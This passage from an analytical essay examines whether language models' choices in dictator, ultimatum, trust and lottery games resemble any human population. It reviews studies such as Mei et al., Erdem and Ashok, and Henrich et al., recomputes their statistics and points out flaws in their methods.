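Mei and colleagues describe this weakness in a footnote. An interrogator who knew that the model always picks A would identify it every time the human picked B or C, and would have to guess only when both picked A. Mei and colleagues decided against this version because Turing's interrogator has no such knowledge. That is a fair reading of Turing, but which population a model resembles depends on the whole spread of its answers, which a researcher can look at directly.

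It is also unclear what a score above the human one means. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine's best possible result in a Turing test should be 50%, since nothing can be more human than a human. If a tie counts as half a win, GPT-4 scored about 57%. In a conversational test, interrogators likewise took GPT-4.5 for the human more often than they did real people. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* considers whether this amounts to failing a test of indistinguishability, and replies that real people also differ in how well they fit an interrogator's idea of a human. The same reply works for games, since someone who always splits evenly would also beat most other people. But this compares GPT-4 to one very conventional person, not to a population.

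### How tightly the models' answers cluster

GPT-4's answers varied much less than the human answers, and GPT-3.5's varied somewhat less. But *AI Behavioral Science*, a set of lecture slides by Mei, Xie and colleagues, describes a default model as "just one subject", and a person who played the dictator game 30 times might well give $50 every time. A model whose answers vary little can therefore still resemble a person, but it is a poor substitute for a sample of people.

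Other chatbots' answers cluster as ChatGPT's do. In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the six games on the July 2024 versions of five leading models, with 50 answers each, and all five gave highly concentrated answers. Llama 3.1 405B did best in the Turing test, averaging 46.4% wins and 24.1% losses, partly because it opened 50 boxes in the bomb game nearly every time. Xie and colleagues conclude that all five models showed a remarkable ability to pass, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost more comparisons than they won, and GPT-3.5 had failed the earlier test for the same reason.

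The Turing test suits a single player better than a population, so Xie and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance between sets of answers. This is roughly the average amount one would have to shift the answers in one set to turn it into the other. The five models were between 20 and 24 from the human players. Gemini often offered nearly the whole sum in the ultimatum game, but no two of the other models were more than 13 apart. Of the 17 model versions in the study, the closest to people was an old one, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, at a distance of 17. Xie and colleagues think this is probably because its answers were relatively varied.

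### Four model families against the same players

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated four of the games with newer models and the same human data. They tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, and two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model made each decision 100 times. In the table, "more" and "less" mark statistically significant differences from the human players. The last row gives the standard deviation of the answers as a share of the possible range, averaged over the five decisions. For people it was 0.231.

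| Compared with people | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift as dictator | more | more | no clear difference | more |
| Ultimatum offer | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference | more |
| Smallest acceptable offer | less | no clear difference | less | less |
| Public goods contribution | no clear difference | more | no clear difference | less |
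| Risk aversion in the bomb game | more | less | more | less |
| Turing tests failed, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Spread of answers | 0.054 | 0.030 | 0.218 | 0.110 |

The models don't all differ from the human pool in the same direction. Three gave more than people did in the dictator game, but in the bomb game two were more cautious than people and two took more risks. If models in general had absorbed a worldwide average, we would expect them to agree more.

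Llama's answers varied almost as much as people's, and it failed the most tests. GPT-4o had less than a quarter of the human spread and passed all five. Wang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models can behave like humans and less capable ones fall short. That may be right, since varied answers don't help if few people give them. But the worked example also predicts this result, because the test favours models that stay on a popular answer, as GPT-4o did when it gave $50 in all 100 dictator games.

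GPT-4o would also accept $1 in all 100 of its turns as responder in the ultimatum game. Fewer than a fifth of the human players would accept that little, but GPT-4o passed that test too.

One reason is that the standard for passing had changed. Wang and colleagues say they count a tie as a success and pass any model that wins or ties more than half of the draws. A random person wins or ties about 61% of the time, so a model can do clearly worse than a person and still pass. By this rule, the 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which won 30.0% of the time and tied 24.7%, would have passed on average. Mei and colleagues counted it as a failure, so passes in the two studies are not comparable.

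How closely a model matches the pool can also depend on the set-up. When Wang and colleagues replaced the open question with a list of 21 options, 11 of the 20 average choices (four models, five decisions) changed significantly. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5's average gift as dictator rose from $35 to $46 when the prompt asked it to explain its decision. The paid web version of ChatGPT mostly behaved like GPT-4, but it invested about $20 on average in the trust game, while GPT-4 invested $46.

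### What a match with a pooled sample can show

A model that wins or ties most of its draws is not making choices that are rare among human players. In 2023 it was useful to learn that a system trained to predict text would split money in ways that people commonly do.

A worldwide average can't show which people the model resembles, because pooling countries can make a choice the most common overall even if it isn't the most common in any of them. Suppose two countries are the same size. In the first, 60% of dictators give nothing and 40% give half. In the second, 60% give a fifth and 40% give half. In the combined data, half is the most common gift at 40%, and the other two are at 30% each. A model that always gives half would win 60% of its draws against the pool but lose 60% against either country alone, with the rest tied.

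The societies that Henrich and colleagues studied differ in much this way. In the dictator game, the most common gift was half the stake among the Orma and a tenth among the Hadza. The MobLab pool has a different problem. Most of its sessions come from the United States, so its most common choices may simply be those of American students.

The same research group has since reproduced the human spread by adding profiles to the prompt rather than relying on a model's default choices. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave a model short profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and varied the numbers until its choices matched those of 78,657 people. Profiles with three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough for a close fit. The result suggests that a model can imitate many kinds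 of people when prompted to, but it does not show which kind, if any, the model resembles when the prompt describes nobody.

MobLab's records include the country of each session, so researchers could rerun the Turing test one country at a time. If GPT-4 beat American players by a wide margin and lost to Chinese or Colombian ones, its good score against the pooled players would mostly reflect where the students were. Similar scores across countries would be the first real evidence that GPT-4 resembles a worldwide average, at least among students.

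## The case for no human population

Erdem and Ashok gave seven models 14 of the INTRA questions, which concern choices about money, and compared their answers with those from each of 53 countries. The models formed a separate group that included only one country, Tanzania. If this result holds up, the models resemble neither Western populations nor a worldwide average.

The seven models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek R1. Each answered the questionnaire 100 times in 2025, each time in a fresh session. Erdem and Ashok used the median answer to each question, both for each model and for the human respondents in each country. The prompt named no country or profile, so these are the models' default choices. Erdem and Ashok also told the models that no calculation was needed, a sentence that isn't in the original questionnaire, but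 the answers still look calculated.

### Bids equal to the expected value

Eight of the questions ask for the most a respondent would pay to play or avoid a lottery. Erdem and Ashok publish averages for the models alone and for models and countries together. The last column of the table comes from subtracting the models-only averages from the combined ones.

| Offer | Expected value | Models (median) | Countries (average) |
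|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $10 | $91 | $91 | $29 |
| 90% chance of $100 | $90 | $90 | $30 |
| 60% chance of $100 | $60 | $60 | $15 |
| 10% chance of $100 | $10 | $10 | $3 |
| 60% chance of $400 | $240 | $240 | $30 |
| 60% chance of $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $178 |
| Avoiding a 60% chance of losing $80 | $48 | $48 | $25 |
| Avoiding a 60% chance of losing $100 | $60 | $60 | $32 |

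The models' median bid equals the expected value in every row. People bid a quarter of that value for a 60% chance of $100, an eighth for the same chance of $400, and 3% when the prize is $10,000. If a bid is the sure amount a person values as much as the lottery, then bidding $15 for a 60% chance of $100 implies a coefficient of risk aversion, r, of about 0.73, while the models' $60 bid implies an r of zero.

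In the last two rows, people would pay only about half the expected loss to avoid the gamble, so they prefer to take the risk. *Risk Preferences Around the World* reported that in all 53 countries the average respondent was cautious about gains and risk seeking about losses, but the models show neither tendency. This difference is the best evidence that the models match no population, because it comes directly from the answers rather than from a method of grouping them.

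People also have a clear reason not to answer this way. A student who paid $6,000 for the largest lottery would have a 40% chance of losing all of it. A model has no savings to lose, and it can easily fill in the blank by multiplying the 0.6 chance of winning by the $10,000 prize.

The models agree closely but not perfectly. The published figures imply that one model bid only $10 for the lottery in the first row, which always pays at least $10. Another bid $5,750 instead of $6,000, a trivial difference. All seven medians were identical on four of the eight lotteries.

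Two further questions pair a possible loss with a possible win. One asks how large the win must be to make up for an equal chance of losing $25. The models' median answer was $25, which is enough for someone who considers only expected value, while the country average was about $51. People commonly want a possible win to be about twice the possible loss, a tendency called loss aversion, but most of the models showed none.

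### How the grouping works

Erdem and Ashok treated each country and each model as a list of 14 answers. To measure how far apart two lists are, they used the correlation distance:

d = 1 − ρ

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two lists. It is 1 when their answers rise and fall exactly in step, 0 when there is no such relation, and −1 when one list falls exactly as the other rises. The distance therefore runs from 0 to 2.

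This measure ignores the overall size of the answers. Someone who bids a third of the expected value on every lottery is at a distance of zero from someone who bids the full expected value, although the first person is very cautious and the second isn't cautious at all. That is an odd property in a study of attitudes to risk. The distance separates people from models only because people bid a smaller share of the expected value as the prizes grow.

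The program then builds a tree, called a dendrogram, by joining the two closest lists, then the next closest, until everything is connected. The distance between a joined group and any other list is the average of its members' distances to that list. Lists that join near the bottom of the tree are similar, and cutting the tree at some height divides the lists into groups.

Erdem and Ashok chose among versions of this method using the silhouette index, which compares each list's average distance from its own group with its average distance from the nearest other group. Correlation distance scored 0.917 out of a maximum of 1, and the three alternatives each scored about 0.552.

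### How much one lottery can matter

The answers range from zero to tens of thousands of dollars. A researcher would normally standardize them first, subtracting each question's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a question about $10,000 counts no more than one about $10. Erdem and Ashok mention standardized answers for a later step but not for the tree. If they built the tree from dollar amounts, one or two questions may have determined its shape.

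The published medians show that, in raw dollars, a single answer could be enough to group a country with the models. The models' largest answer by far is their $6,000 bid for the $10,000 lottery. A typical country, represented by the median across all 60 lists, bids $100 for that lottery, and its largest answer is the $1,000 that respondents want in ten years in place of $100 now. The correlation between the two lists is about 0.01. Raising the country's bid to $6,000 while leaving its other 13 answers unchanged brings the correlation to 0.99. Even a bid of $2,000, a third of the lottery's expected value, brings it to 0.90.

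The high silhouette score, 0.917, also supports this conclusion, though only indirectly. It means that a typical list is about twelve times as far from the other group as from its own. Standardized answers from dozens of countries would be unlikely to agree that closely, but lists dominated by one or two large amounts easily could.

The later step was a principal component analysis, which replaces the 14 answers with a few combined scores. The first component is the weighted sum of answers that varies most across the lists, the second captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on. Three components accounted for 79% of the variance, and the first alone for 48%. The eight bids in the table each contribute 10% to 14% of the first component, so it is in effect a scale of how much a respondent bids. The models and Tanzania are both at the high end of this scale.

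Erdem and Ashok then divided the lists into three groups by k-means, a method that assigns each list to the nearest of three group averages. One group contained the models and Tanzania, another contained only Georgia, and the third contained the remaining 40 countries. These groups include 42 countries in total, but the tree has 48 and the full dataset has 53. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

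Because this step used standardized answers, the size of the $10,000 lottery alone can't explain the Tanzania result. But one country's median respondent wanted $15,000 in a year in place of $100 now, and that answer accounts for about 96% of the variance in the patience question across the 60 lists. The models' $105 and the typical $200 are therefore only 0.05 standard deviations apart, while on the $10,000 lottery the models and the typical country are 3.1 apart. Unless Erdem and Ashok dropped the extreme country, the patience question hardly affected the result, and a country much less patient than the models could still end up close to them by bidding high.

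The models' own bids also helped determine the axis that sets them apart. Seven almost identical lists of bids at one extreme add a lot of variance, and the first component is the direction in which the bids vary most. A cleaner method would derive the components from the countries alone and then plot the models on them.

### Why Tanzania?

One of the 53 countries in the data had to be the nearest to the models, and it may still be far from them. Erdem and Ashok don't report Tanzania's answers, but they do report averages and standard deviations. With the models' share subtracted, these imply that no country's median bid for the $10,000 lottery was above about $2,900. Tanzania's median bid was therefore less than half the models', and Tanzania was probably grouped with them because other countries bid even less.

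A relatively high bid from a poor country needs no special explanation. L'Haridon and Vieider found that people in poorer countries were more tolerant of risk, and in the Global Preference Survey sub-Saharan Africa was the region where people were most willing to take risks.

Tanzania also resembles the models in its attitude to losses. *The Impact of Culture on Loss Aversion* (Wang, Rieger and Hens, 2017) divided the smallest win that respondents would accept by the loss they risked. This ratio averaged 2.0 across the INTRA countries and was by far the highest in Georgia, at 7.5. In Tanzania it was about 1, which means no loss aversion, and the models' median answer to the $25 question gives the same ratio. But Luxembourg and Bosnia were also close to 1, and neither grouped with the models, so Tanzania's match with them probably comes mostly from the lottery bids.

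Erdem and Ashok suggest that the likeness comes from raters in East Africa, such as the Kenyans who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. Tanzania offers employers similar advantages, since English is well established there and nearly everyone speaks Swahili. If East African raters decide which answers a model learns to prefer, the model might pick up some of their judgements and ways of speaking.

Little evidence supports this explanation. Raters who label toxic text don't judge what a lottery is worth, and the only raters the paper documents in any detail were Kenyan, not Tanzanian. The models also came from three companies, one of them Chinese, so the explanation requires either that all three used East African raters or that the raters' influence passed from one company's models to another's. If raters had passed on their values, the effect should be clearest in questions about values, but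 Atari and colleagues found that the populations closest to GPT on those questions were mostly WEIRD.

The explanation predicts that Kenya should be at least as close to the models as Tanzania is, and that Uganda and Rwanda should be closer than countries with no such workforce. Erdem and Ashok report no result for any of these three countries, but the Global Preference Survey covered them and Tanzania, so researchers could use its questions to test these predictions. The explanation also predicts that the models should share the region's level of patience, but sub-Saharan Africa is less patient than the world average and the models are far more patient.

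Erdem and Ashok themselves caution that statistical closeness may not reflect cultural or cognitive similarity, and that nobody can trace the likeness to training without access to the training data. A more basic question is which of the 14 answers brought Tanzania close. Answering it wouldn't require the companies' cooperation, because the INTRA answers are public.

### Checking the discount factors

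Erdem and Ashok also claim that several models gave incoherent answers about delayed payments. The claim depends on two answers, the amount X due in one year and the amount Y due in ten years that would each be as attractive as $100 now. With the present-bias factor β and the yearly discount factor δ, both are worth $100 today, so β × δ × X = β × δ¹⁰ × Y. Dividing both sides by β × δ × Y leaves δ⁹ = X/Y, and therefore

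δ = (X/Y)^(1/9)

Since β × δ × X equals 100, β is 100 / (δ × X). The table applies these formulas to the published medians. Its last two rows combine the models' lowest and highest answers to show the range of δ that the medians allow.

| Answers | X | Y | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 lists, median | $200 | $1,000 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Models, median | $105 | $259 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Models, lowest possible δ | $100 | $310 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
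| Models, highest possible δ | $110 | $150 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Erdem and Ashok report a δ above 1 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which would mean that these models valued a payment more the later it came. The medians in the same paper rule this out. A δ above 1 requires Y, the amount asked for in ten years, to be smaller than X, the amount asked for in one year, but the smallest median Y was $150 and the largest median X was $110. Calculating δ for each run and then taking the median could explain the reported values only if each of the four models asked for less in ten years than in one year in about half of its runs. Inverting the fraction would also give values above 1, but for all seven models, not just these four.

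Erdem and Ashok report a β of 1.13 for Gemini and consider the other models' values sensible, but at least four models, rather than one, should have had a β above 1. The formula gives 1.13 for an X of $100 and a Y of $310, so Gemini's answers seem to have added nothing for waiting one year and $210 for waiting ten. The published mean, median and standard deviation of X fit three models at $100, three at $105 and one at $110. Any model that answers $100 has a β of 1/δ, which is above 1 because every Y was at least $150. A model that answers $105 has a β above 1 if its Y is more than about $163. The published figures for Y allow at most two models below that amount, so at least one of the three models at $105 should also have had a β above 1.

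Wang and colleagues found a pattern in every INTRA country that corresponds to a β below 1, but at least four of the seven models had the opposite pattern. On this point, the corrected figures are stronger evidence than the paper's own figures that the models resemble no human population.

The median answers also suggest that the models applied ordinary interest rates. The median for Y, $259, is what $100 becomes after ten years at 10% compound interest, while the median for X corresponds to 5% interest. A model that applied different rates like these to the two questions would produce a β above 1 by accident.

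The models were also inconsistent in a simpler way. Another question offers $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month, which is nearly 12% more for waiting a month. No model required more than 10% extra to wait a year, so all seven should have waited. They split five to two, but Erdem and Ashok don't say which answer they coded as 1, so it's unclear whether two or five took the smaller payment.

The last loss question is also faulty. As printed, it offers a 50% chance of losing $100 and a 50% chance of losing Y, and asks for the smallest Y that would make the lottery acceptable, but no positive amount would. In the original questionnaire, the University of Zurich's *International test of risk attitudes*, the second outcome is a win. Erdem and Ashok repeat the faulty wording in their sample prompt and describe the question as a trade-off between two symmetric risks, so the models may well have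 received it in that form. The models' medians ranged from $100 to $250, a much wider spread relative to the stake than on most of the lotteries. If the models did receive the faulty wording, they and the human respondents answered different questions, and this item doesn't belong in the comparison.

Erdem and Ashok posted the paper on 15 July 2025, and its public record shows no revision since. These faults do not affect the lottery bids, which are the most reliable part of the study.

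### A rule instead of a population

Erdem and Ashok suggest that their result differs from that of Atari and colleagues because of the format of the questions. The World Values Survey items were multiple choice, while most of the INTRA questions let the models name any amount, which may have let them express their own financial views. Format may well matter, but the results may also differ because the survey's questions about religion, unlike many questions about money, can't be answered by calculation.

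If the models were simply calculating, their answers should diverge when the calculation gets harder or no longer settles the answer. Some evidence suggests they do. In the bomb game, finding the risk-neutral answer takes more than one multiplication, and of the four models Wang, Yao and colleagues tested, two were more cautious than people and two were less cautious. Other studies, using other tests, have found models to be risk averse. So whether models bid the expected value may depend more on this kind of question than on the models.

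No single calculation gives the right investment advice. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* gave leading models the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, in each country's language. The advice differed between models but hardly changed from country to country. It was closer to the advice sold to ordinary investors than to what academic finance would recommend. This again suggests that the models draw on a kind of writing about money rather than on any nation's habits.

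The models' answers to one INTRA question may not fit the view of them as calculators. An urn holds 30 red balls and 70 that are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion, and the respondent bets on red or yellow to win $100. With no reason to expect more blue balls than yellow ones, the chance of yellow averages 35%, so a pure calculator would bet on yellow. All seven models gave the same answer, which was also the majority answer in roughly three quarters of the countries. If Erdem and Ashok coded the first option, red, as 0, that answer was red, and the models gave up some expected value for known odds, as many people do in such experiments.

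The comparison with national medians also leaves out individuals. Some people surely bid $60 for a 60% chance of $100, perhaps because they have taken a statistics course. INTRA recorded each respondent's major, so researchers could count how many bid the expected value on every lottery and check what they studied. If most countries have such people, the models resemble a type of person, even though they resemble no country.

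## Sharing games and the range of human societies

Language models' choices may be easier to match to a particular human population in the dictator and ultimatum games than in lotteries, because a lottery's average payoff can be calculated, while no calculation determines how much to give a stranger. Researchers have also run these games with an unusually wide range of people, including foragers, herders and fishers as well as students.

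### What people in different societies give and refuse

Henrich and colleagues first studied 15 small-scale societies, where average ultimatum offers ranged from 25% to 57%. Rejections were rare and methods varied between sites, so several of the same researchers ran a second study with stricter scripts and random samples of adults. In *Homo Æqualis*, Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009) report results from this second set of 15 societies, some of which were also in the first. Responders said in advance which of eleven possible offers, from nothing to the whole sum, they would accept, so the data also cover offers that nobody made.

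The table gives averages for 11 of the societies. The last two columns show the lowest and highest offers that a responder would accept, each averaged across responders.

| Society | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Lowest acceptable | Highest acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania | 26% | 26% | 25% | 100% |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 26% | 27% | 7% | 100% |
| Emory University students, US | 32% | 41% | 21% | 100% |
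| Gusii, Kenya | 33% | 40% | 38% | 100% |
| Maragoli, Kenya | 35% | 25% | 30% | 100% |
| Yasawa, Fiji | 35% | 40% | 6% | 95% |
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | 41% | 51% | 37% | 83% |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 41% | 44% | 20% | 93% |
| Accra, Ghana | 42% | 44% | 13% | 88% |
| Sanquianga, Colombia | 47% | 48% | 12% | 88% |
| Rural Missouri, US | 47% | 48% | 28% | not measured |

Across all 15 societies, the average dictator gift lies between 26% and 47%, and the average lowest acceptable offer between 6% and 38%. A model outside these ranges differs from every society's average, but not from every person, since some people give nothing and a few give nearly everything.

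Generosity in the dictator game is weak evidence that a model resembles Western populations. In the dictator column, rural Missourians and the fishing communities of Sanquianga both give 47%, while American students give 32%. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017) also cites a review of 25 years of dictator experiments, which found that people in less developed countries give more, and treats this as a possible conflict with the ultimatum results. So a model that splits evenly as dictator does not closely resemble the Western students who dominate the literature, and it could resemble several other groups.

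### Ten open models as dictators

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a dictator game about 120 times each. Some prompts asked the model to advise the dictator, and others, written in the first or third person, asked it to play. The figures in the table are sums of the published regression coefficients for prompts that did not ask for reasons.

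| Model | Gift when advising | Gift when playing (two wordings) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% and 20% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% and 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% and 51% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% and 47% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% and 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% and 46% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% and 54% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% and 49% |
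| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% and 54% |

Cook and colleagues conclude that most models favour equal splits. This is a fair summary, but only three of the ten models (Scout and the two Phi reasoning models) stay within the human range of 26% to 47% under both wordings of the game. Changing the wording shifts the share Mistral Small 3.1 gives by more than the difference between the Hadza and people in rural Missouri. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference.

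Gemma 3's zeros don't seem to come from a tendency to answer zero regardless of the game. In a control game where the other player chooses which of the two shares to take, even a selfish player should split evenly, and Gemma offered about half.

Under the game's unusual rule, the dictator kept the whole pot if the other player rejected the offer. Phi 4 still justified offering 40% on the basis that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is a reason to be generous in the ultimatum game, but here Phi 4 would have earned more from a rejection. Gemma 3 made the same mistake when justifying a low offer, reasoning that the other player would take something rather than nothing. If models confuse the two games, some of their even splits reflect misplaced caution rather than a preference for equality. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the experimental literature probably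 affects the models' answers, but they don't try to separate its effect from that of preference.

They did find that offers moved towards zero when they disguised the game by recasting the dictator as a currency trader deciding on a discount for an institutional buyer. But few human traders would give such a buyer a discount out of fairness, so the shift doesn't by itself show that the models differ from people.

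### The Fehr–Schmidt function

To compare models with people, Cook and colleagues used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. A player who gets x while the other gets y has utility

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The weight α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. (This β has nothing to do with present bias.) Suppose a dictator gives away a share p of the pot, up to half. She keeps 1 − p and is ahead by 1 − 2p, so

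U = (1 − p) − β(1 − 2p) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)p

If β is above one half, the last term grows with p, so she does better with every extra cent she gives until the split is even. Beyond that point she would lose money and fall behind, so she gives half. If β is below one half, she gives nothing. With $10 to divide and a β of 0.6, keeping everything is worth 4 to her, giving $3 is worth 4.6 and giving $5 is worth 5. With a β of 0.4, the same choices are worth 6, 5.4 and 5.

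Under the formula, a gift of $3 is therefore never anyone's single best choice. Fehr and Schmidt wrote that human data refute this prediction, as Barr and colleagues point out. A language model that always gives half fits the formula better than people do.

Cook and colleagues swap the two letters and report the weights as logarithms. Converted back, the weight on being ahead is 0.17 for Maverick and between 1.5 (Phi 4) and 3.7 (OLMo 2) for the other models with estimates. Gemma has no estimate because its answers never varied. The paper quotes human averages of 0.42 and 0.49 from a meta-analysis. It isn't clear whether the letters are swapped for these figures too, but both are below 1.5, so every model with an estimate except Maverick comes out as more averse to inequality than the human average either way.

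An experiment like this cannot determine exactly how much weight a model puts on being ahead (β) or behind (α). The estimates also include a third parameter, λ, for the size of random variation in the model's choices. The experiment reveals only how quickly offers become rarer below and above an even split. Those rates depend on (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ respectively, so there are two measurements for three unknowns. Phi 4's published values are 1.5 for β, 1.8 for α and 0.31 for λ. If one halves λ and lowers β to 1.0 and α to 0.7, the formula predicts the same offers.

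The published sizes also imply, strangely, that a model would burn its own money to avoid being ahead. At a weight of 2 on being ahead, holding $6 against the other player's $4 is worth 2, while burning $2 so that both hold $4 is worth 4. No dictator game can show whether a model would do this. The offers support only the narrower conclusion that when a model's offers peak at an even split, its weight on being ahead is above one half, while the human average is below it.

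### Ten models and villagers in Meghalaya

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) takes its human benchmark from *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011). Andersen and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in eight villages in Meghalaya, a state in north-east India, so the comparison is a cross-cultural test, although Polachek and colleagues present it mainly as a test of stakes. Each of the 458 proposers divided a sum of between 20 rupees (less than two hours' wages) and 20,000 rupees (about 1,600 hours' wages).

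These villagers offered 19% on average, a lower average than in any society from either round of fieldwork. The instructions probably explain much of this. Andersen and colleagues wanted many low offers so that they could study rejections, and they told proposers that a responder who cares about money should accept any offer, so the smallest offer would earn the most. The 19% is therefore weak evidence of what villagers would offer without this advice.

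The models received the same text after a request to respond as if human, so their choices are not quite the defaults. Each model answered 300 times at each stake.

| Proposer | Tested | Average offer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | published 2011 | 19% | 24% | 17% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 45% | 50% | 44% | 43% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 38% | 45% | 35% | 37% | 37% |
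| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 37% | 39% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | Feb–May 2025 | 34% | 35% | 36% | 37% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Feb–May 2025 | 28% | 9% | 39% | 39% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | Feb–May 2025 | 23% | 17% | 18% | 32% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Nov 2025 | 20% | 23% | 37% | 8% | 14% |
| Kimi K1.5 | Feb 2025 | 6% | 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Feb 2025 | 4% | 6% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
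| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 2% | 6% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

(Two of the names may be wrong. The technical identifiers in the appendix are those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.)

On average, Opus offered the same share as the villagers and GPT-4 came close, but both models differed from the villagers at individual stakes. The villagers' share fell steadily as the stakes grew, while GPT-4's nearly doubled between 20 and 2,000 rupees. Opus offered more than twice the villagers' share at 200 rupees and little more than half of it at 2,000. The averages are similar partly because far more villagers played for small stakes, where they offered larger shares, than for large ones. If every stake counted equally, as it does for the models, the villagers' average would be 17%.

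The models also played for a fifth stake of 200,000 rupees, which the villagers did not. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that offered a smaller share with every increase in the stake, including the fifth, but it offered almost nothing. GPT-5.1's share fell slightly over the villagers' four stakes and then rose to 48% at the fifth. It barely followed the advice to offer little, and its 45% average is close to what students offer without such advice.

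Polachek and colleagues also had the ten models play the dictator game. Five gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure of strategic reasoning, because only a proposer's offer can be rejected. Some human groups also give more as dictators on average. The Maragoli gave 35% as dictators and offered 25% in the ultimatum game, and the Samburu, Kenyan herders, gave 40% and offered 35%. GPT-4, which gave about 49% as dictator, had a much larger gap than either group. The ultimatum instructions contain a longer argument for low offers than the dictator instructions do, so the wording may have led the model to offer less.

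DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in two published examples that reasoning goes back and forth between the advice in its instructions and the request to act human. In both, it noted that people often reject offers below 20% and that proposers tend to offer 30% to 40%. It chose to offer 5 rupees out of 20, though its most common offer overall was 1 rupee. The model seems to have predicted what people do and weighed that against the advice. Repeating the request to respond as a human raised Kimi K1.5's offers by an estimated 30 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 then offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 answers.

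### Models that give away more than half

None of these ten models offered more than half on average at any stake. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, did find such hyper-fair offers, using plainer prompts and mostly smaller models. Their six models divided sums from $10 to $10,000, either playing for themselves or advising a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. Each combination ran 50 times.

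The second column of the table comes from their regressions. It shows the case most like a human experiment, in which the model plays for itself against a person. The stake is $100. The regressions fit GPT-5 mini and Mistral poorly, so those two figures are rough.

| Model | Average offer, all cases | Offer to a person, $100 | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 17% | 0.2% |
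| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 17% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 33% | 50% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 86% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 71% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 82% | 36% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' answers into three modes, which are selfish, human-like (roughly even splits) and altruistic (offers above half). A single model can show all three. Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92% of $10, but advised a person playing with another person to offer about 1%.

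GPT-5 mini offers 8% on average, well below the average of any society in either round. If people refuse any offer under 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, GPT-5 mini loses about 60% of what it could earn when it plays them, because many of its offers are too small. Llama 3.2 and Mistral offer more on average than Lamalera, the most generous society in these studies.

GPT-5 mini made low offers while GPT-5.1 offered 45%, even though both are OpenAI models tested within a few months of each other and GPT-5.1's instructions urged it to be mean. The request to respond as a human may explain the difference, and the models also differ in size. Either way, OpenAI's models don't all fall in one place in the human range.

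### Why people make hyper-fair offers

In Lamalera, the Indonesian whaling village, the average offer was 57%, but 12 of the 19 proposers offered exactly half, so the other seven must have averaged about 69%. Henrich and colleagues link this generosity to the whale hunt, because Lamalera ranked highest of the 15 societies for how much its economy depends on cooperation between non-relatives. A proposer given ten packs of cigarettes may have treated them like a catch, which nobody there keeps for himself.

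Nobody knows whether people in Lamalera would refuse a hyper-fair offer (one of more than half), because the responders never saw the proposers' real offers. The experimenter showed them offers he had made up, many of them low, and they rejected 4 of 20.

Papua New Guinea has better evidence on refusals. The Au offered 43% on average in the first round and the Gnau 38%, so only some proposers offered more than half. Au responders rejected 8 of 30 offers, though only one of the 30 was as low as 20%. The Gnau rejected 10 of 25. Both groups rejected even offers above half, which Henrich and colleagues attribute to the debt that a large gift creates. That debt also gives proposers a reason to be generous. *Market integration, reciprocity and fairness in rural Papua New Guinea*, a report on the two villages, describes an elaborate system of exchange between their people.

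The textbook authors at CORE Econ, in *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, mention another possible motive: some responders may dislike a very unequal outcome even when it favours them. Barr and colleagues show how that could work with a formula in which the discomfort grows with the square of the gap:

U = x − (w/4)(x − y)²

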